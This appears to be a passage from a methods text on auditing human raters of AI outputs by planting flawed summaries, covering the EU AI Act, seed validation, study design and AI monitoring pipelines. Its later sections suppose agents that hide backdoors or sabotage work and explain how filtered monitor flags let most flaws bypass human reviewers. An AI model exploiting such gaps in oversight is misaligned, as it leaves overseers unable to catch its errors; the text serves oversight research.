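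### What the EU's AI Act requires

The final Act did not adopt Walter's idea. Its provision on human oversight, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the fourth paragraph, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider must supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias.

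The article does not require anyone to plant errors or measure a catch rate. A provider might satisfy the part on automation bias with training or an on-screen warning, but an overseer who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers also neglects causes that arise where people use the system. For instance, the employer is usually responsible for a heavy workload. A planted-item test would include such causes if it were run in the workplace, but not if the provider ran it in its own laboratory.

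These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A later standard could recommend planted items as a way to show that oversight is effective.

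### Defining the decision and writing the flaw

Suppose a company's AI system summarises research on the four-day week, and raters approve or reject each summary before clients see it. The company also trains the system on their decisions. The company wants to know how many flawed summaries the raters approve, and whether they approve more of them when they like the conclusion.

The company first has to define the decision it is auditing. Here, raters should approve a summary if its conclusion follows from the evidence it reports. Otherwise they should reject it and mark the faulty sentence. The mark shows whether a rater found the flaw or merely disliked the conclusion, much as reviewers' comments did in Bohannon's lichen sting.

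Next, the company writes a sound summary and puts one flaw into it. The sound version might report that 180 of a firm's 200 employees answered a survey, that 75% of respondents said they got more done in a four-day week, and that most of the firm's employees therefore felt more productive. That conclusion follows because 135 of the 200 said so. The flawed version changes 180 to 12, so only nine people are known to have felt more productive and the conclusion no longer follows. A careful rater can see this without consulting another source.

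Lavinda's protocol for testing AI systems on scientific results, *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), specifies a record to keep for each such pair: the exact text of both versions, the expected conclusion, the range of acceptable answers, and who checked them and when. Such a record would have prevented the dispute over the 2018 "grievance studies" papers, whose authors later described them as more extreme than they were. The record also reveals accidental changes. In Lavinda's small pilot, which tested a chatbot on chemistry results, three of the five flawed versions changed more than the one fact intended.

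The pilot also gives a reason to score corrections separately from catches. In one case, the chatbot noticed that a volume in litres should have been in millilitres but kept the wrong yield, 51.2% instead of about 55.5%. A rater who finds a flaw and replaces it with another error has not made the summary safe to send. If the raters' job includes correcting summaries, the company should record whether the corrected version is right.

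### Checking that the flaws are real

Independent experts then have to confirm that each flaw is real and that a rater could find it, as biologists did for Bohannon. Wu and Lu evidently lacked an adequate check, because at least one of their "faulty" Linux patches was correct. Recent datasets of planted errors, which researchers built mainly to test AI models, indicate roughly how often a plausible planted flaw turns out not to be a flaw.

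*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of these datasets was made. AI models turned experiments from published machine-learning papers into short proposals, then wrote a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. People with graduate training in the field checked 210 pairs. They first judged which version was sounder without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real. From their verdicts, the paper estimates that 86% of the dataset's 1,858 pairs are valid (interval 81% to 91%).

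When the checkers rejected a flaw, they usually agreed that it had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse. Some saw the change as a reasonable alternative. Others thought its effect depended on assumptions the proposal did not state. Summaries of policy research can have the same problem. Experts may disagree about whether a survey of 60 people is too small for the conclusion drawn from it. They would be much less likely to disagree about a flaw that changed 180 replies to 12.

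Invalid seeds also tend to be more common among the items that evaluators miss. The checkers considered 93% of pairs valid when at least two of three strong AI models had got them right, but only 66% when all three had got them wrong. An audit with unchecked seeds would therefore count some approvals of sound work as misses. Suppose that 14% of the supposedly flawed items are sound, and that evaluators reject 70% of the real flaws and 10% of the sound items. The measured catch rate would be 62% instead of 70%, and a third of the apparent misses would be correct approvals.

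Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) got a higher validity rate in *FLAWS*. They had AI models insert errors that undermine the main claims of research papers, producing 713 flawed papers. Two annotators independently checked a sample of 58 errors and agreed that 57 were valid. With a sample this small, the true share of invalid errors could be as high as 9%, but the result is still encouraging. The kind of error may explain part of the difference, since a false statement about a paper's main claim is probably easier to recognise as wrong than a debatable choice of method.

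Xi and colleagues used papers that had passed peer review at a major conference, because an evaluator who found a genuine mistake instead of the planted one would have been marked wrong. The experiments with fabricated manuscripts showed that peer review misses many errors, so an auditor should also have experts check the supposedly clean versions.

Both teams discarded flaws that AI models found easily. Xi and colleagues used two models to write errors, and only 7% of one model's errors passed this filter. The filter suits a benchmark meant to separate strong AI models from weak ones, but it would distort an audit of people because the remaining flaws are, by design, harder than the original set. A catch rate based on them would probably be too low.

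An auditor can also start from mistakes that AI systems made without being told to. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects sound and flawed solutions in medicine, law, coding and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors. Its medical set contains AI-written answers to difficult questions, and experts considered only 222 of the 319 items unambiguous enough to use. At that rate, a company that wants 16 usable items would need to prepare about 23.

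For the audit of summaries, two experts who did not write the seeds would review every version. Ebadian and colleagues had only one person check each pair, so they could not measure how often experts disagreed. Raters will see the flawed version without the sound one beside it, so the company also needs to know whether the flaw is visible that way. In Ebadian and colleagues' experiments, AI models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored proposals one at a time than when they compared the two versions.

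A third expert can therefore read only the flawed version. If experts cannot find a flaw unaided, missing it is poor evidence that a rater was careless. The company may still include a few such flaws, because real outputs could contain them, but it should report them separately. It should also let raters challenge the answer key after the audit, because a rater may have approved a supposedly flawed summary for a good reason that neither the author nor the experts considered.

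### Measuring views and assigning versions

Mahoney guessed his reviewers' views from the journal they worked for, but the company should ask its raters for theirs. It could survey them on several policies a month before the first planted item, so that the questions about the four-day week do not stand out. Suppose it finds 21 supporters and 21 opponents who are willing to take part. The company leaves raters with no opinion out of this comparison because neither version of the item would match their views.

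Each of the 16 summaries needs four versions: flawed or clean, and favourable or unfavourable to the four-day week. The company can reverse the conclusion in the survey example just by changing "more" to "less" in both places. Koehler's telepathy reports combined good and bad methods with welcome and unwelcome results in the same way.

Every rater sees all 16 summaries, but only one version of each, because near-duplicates can give a test away, as they almost did in the homeopathy experiment. Four lists keep the versions apart:

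| Summaries | List A | List B | List C | List D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Flawed, favourable | Clean, favourable | Flawed, unfavourable | Clean, unfavourable |
| 5–8 | Clean, favourable | Flawed, unfavourable | Clean, unfavourable | Flawed, favourable |
| 9–12 | Flawed, unfavourable | Clean, unfavourable | Flawed, favourable | Clean, favourable |
| 13–16 | Clean, unfavourable | Flawed, favourable | Clean, favourable | Flawed, unfavourable |

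A computer randomly assigns the supporters to the lists, then the opponents, and shuffles the order in which each rater sees the summaries. Emerson and colleagues also assigned their reviewers at random, whereas the 2018 hoaxers chose which journals to approach and where to resubmit. Ten or 11 raters see each version of each summary, so an unusually convincing summary affects all four conditions about equally.

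Favourable summaries are congenial to supporters, and unfavourable summaries are congenial to opponents. Each rater therefore judges four flawed and four clean summaries of each kind, congenial and uncongenial. With 42 raters, that makes 168 judgements in each of the four cells, slightly more than the number calculated earlier for detecting a 15-point difference when each rater's judgements are only weakly correlated with one another.

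The equal split matters as much as the total. If 35 of the 42 raters supported the four-day week, there would still be 168 judgements per cell, but five-sixths of the congenial ones would concern favourable summaries. Anything else that made favourable summaries more convincing would then look like a congeniality effect. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, that influence would affect congenial and uncongenial judgements equally and cancel out.

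### Notice, interception and reporting

Before the audit, the company tells the raters that some summaries over the coming months will be tests. It also tells them who will see the results and that missing a flaw will not affect their pay or their jobs. It does not reveal which summaries are planted or that it is comparing congenial and uncongenial conclusions. The surgical journals gave their reviewers similarly vague notice. At the end, the company explains the full purpose and identifies the planted summaries, so that raters do not continue to believe a survey the company invented.

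If each rater handles about 800 real summaries a month, 16 planted ones make up 2% of the work, which is within the range airports use. At that rate, the audit should not make flaws much more common, though it may make raters somewhat more alert.

The company must also stop every planted summary before it reaches a client or enters the training data. One of Wu and Lu's patches got past their safeguards, and an automatic block is safer than relying on someone to remember to step in. The company can give each planted summary a hidden identifier, block anything that has one from leaving the review system, and test the block with a harmless item first.

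The company should keep the raters' decisions, like the summaries, out of its training data. If it trained its system on the decisions, each approval of a flawed but congenial summary would reward the failure that the audit is meant to measure. Decisions on the clean versions should be excluded too, because the surveys they describe are also fictional.

Finally, the company reports results for groups and does not use them to discipline individuals. Each rater sees only eight flawed summaries. A rater who catches 60% of flaws on average has about a 5% chance of catching two or fewer out of eight, so if all 42 raters were that good, about two would score that low by chance. Employers that punish staff for clicking on a single fake phishing e-mail also judge individuals on too little evidence. A manager may need to talk to a rater who never marks a flaw, but the company should base any further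 step on a larger sample of ordinary work.

### What the results would show

Suppose the results matched the invented example in the chapter on estimation, where evaluators approved about 45% of flawed summaries when they liked the conclusion and 30% when they did not. They also approved more of the sound summaries when they liked the conclusion, so the company could conclude that its evaluators required more evidence to reject a conclusion they liked.

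The audit would not show that 45% of the flawed congenial summaries in ordinary work reach clients, because the AI system's own flaws may be harder or easier to spot than the planted ones. It would not measure how often the system makes mistakes. It also would not reveal automation bias, because every summary carries the same label.

A null result would also need careful interpretation. If raters caught 62% of flaws in congenial summaries and 64% in uncongenial ones, the interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 12 percentage points, so the company could say that a congeniality effect of 20 points was unlikely, but not that its raters were unbiased. If raters caught almost nothing in either condition, the audit would reveal a serious problem with their checking but could hardly detect an effect of their views.

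The planned sample is also too small to show which side is more lenient. Each cell would have only 84 judgements from supporters and 84 from opponents, so the margin of error would be about 14 points for the effect in each group and about 20 points for the difference between the groups. A report that supporters were "more biased" would rest on weak evidence and would probably cause resentment.

One or two odd summaries could also produce much of the overall result. The company can check this by leaving out each summary in turn and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Even if it does not, 16 summaries about the four-day week are little evidence of how the same raters would treat summaries about immigration or gun control, which they may feel more strongly about.

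### The objection that seeds are unlike real failures

A planted flaw is usually simpler than a natural one. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that real research proposals can have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare them with, so they regard their accuracy figures as optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues also expect tests with planted flaws to overstate detection, because people and AI systems behave differently when they suspect a test. An agent that deliberately hid a backdoor might also choose a method no tester had thought of.

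This objection is much stronger against a good score than against a bad one. If reviewers miss most of the flaws that experts can find easily, they probably wouldn't do much better on subtler ones. If they catch 95%, the company has learned only that they can catch the kinds of flaw it planted. They might still miss deliberate sabotage, so the company should not present the score as proof that its agents are under control.

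A defect record like the one Chan and colleagues propose can make the planted flaws more realistic. If 40% of the defects that clients report are conclusions too strong for the evidence, the company can make about 40% of its planted flaws the same kind. If reviewers still catch planted flaws much more often than natural ones, the company can use the planted flaws only for comparisons, such as comparing the same group before and after its workload changes.

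### The objection that nobody can measure views fairly

People may hide unpopular opinions, and a badly worded question can push them toward one side. The company can ask supporters and opponents of the policy to check the wording before the survey goes out. It can also use several questions, so that a single misunderstanding does not cause a rater to be recorded on the wrong side.

With random assignment, the remaining errors can hide a congeniality effect but are unlikely to create one. Putting a rater on the wrong side swaps their congenial and uncongenial summaries in the analysis, which usually shrinks the measured effect. If this happens to 10% of raters, regardless of which list they were assigned, a true effect of 15 points will appear as about 12.

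A more fundamental difficulty is that an opinion differs from a wish. Someone may believe that a four-day week raises productivity without caring much whether it does. The survey can ask how strongly people feel as well as what they believe, and the company can check whether the effect is larger among those who care more. A larger effect would be suggestive, but people who feel strongly may also know more about the subject.

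Employees may also reasonably refuse to tell an employer their political opinions. An outside auditor could run a voluntary survey, keep the individual answers and give the company only the group results. Those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the audit would describe only the raters who took part. Skipping the survey would protect privacy better, but the company could then compare only favourable with unfavourable summaries. If half the raters were lenient towards favourable summaries and half towards unfavourable ones, the two biases would cancel out and the audit would not detect them.

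The company may not need a survey to identify managers' interests. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model by December has an obvious reason to welcome a report that the model is ready. The company can compare such managers with colleagues who have no stake in the date, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Errors that never reach a person

An audit of human reviewers can give an excellent result while most bad outputs bypass them. At an AI company that relies on monitors, a flaw has to pass through several stages before a person can catch it:

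share caught by people = share flagged × share of flags sent to people × human catch rate

Suppose a tester plants 1,000 flaws in the agents' work. Monitors flag 900, another filter sends 300 of these to people, and people catch 180. The human catch rate is 60%, but 820 flaws escape. Even perfect reviewers would have missed the 700 that never reached them. The company would gain more by improving the filter than by training the reviewers.

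Anthropic filters flags heavily enough for this to matter in practice. If people reviewed 50 of every 100,000 flags at random, on average fewer than one of the 900 flagged flaws would reach them. The filters are meant to select the most worrying cases, so serious flaws should have a much better chance, but the published figures do not show how much better. The overall miss rate that Pistillo and colleagues propose would include these losses, but it would reveal almost nothing about the reviewers, because too few flaws would reach them.

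A company therefore needs two tests. In the first, it plants flaws in the agents' original work and records where each one is caught, if at all. In the second, it puts flawed and clean cases directly into the reviewers' queue, with enough of each to measure how well people judge what they see. The second test should use the same summaries and flags that reviewers normally receive. If an AI system summarizes a long transcript and leaves out the suspicious step, a reviewer who approves the case has not overlooked anything in the summary.

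Neither test will reveal natural errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant. To find those, experts have to examine a random sample of the work that monitors never flagged. This is expensive when serious errors are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious error, experts would have to read about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. A company could afford that only for short outputs, or for a small class of work where an error would do the most harm.
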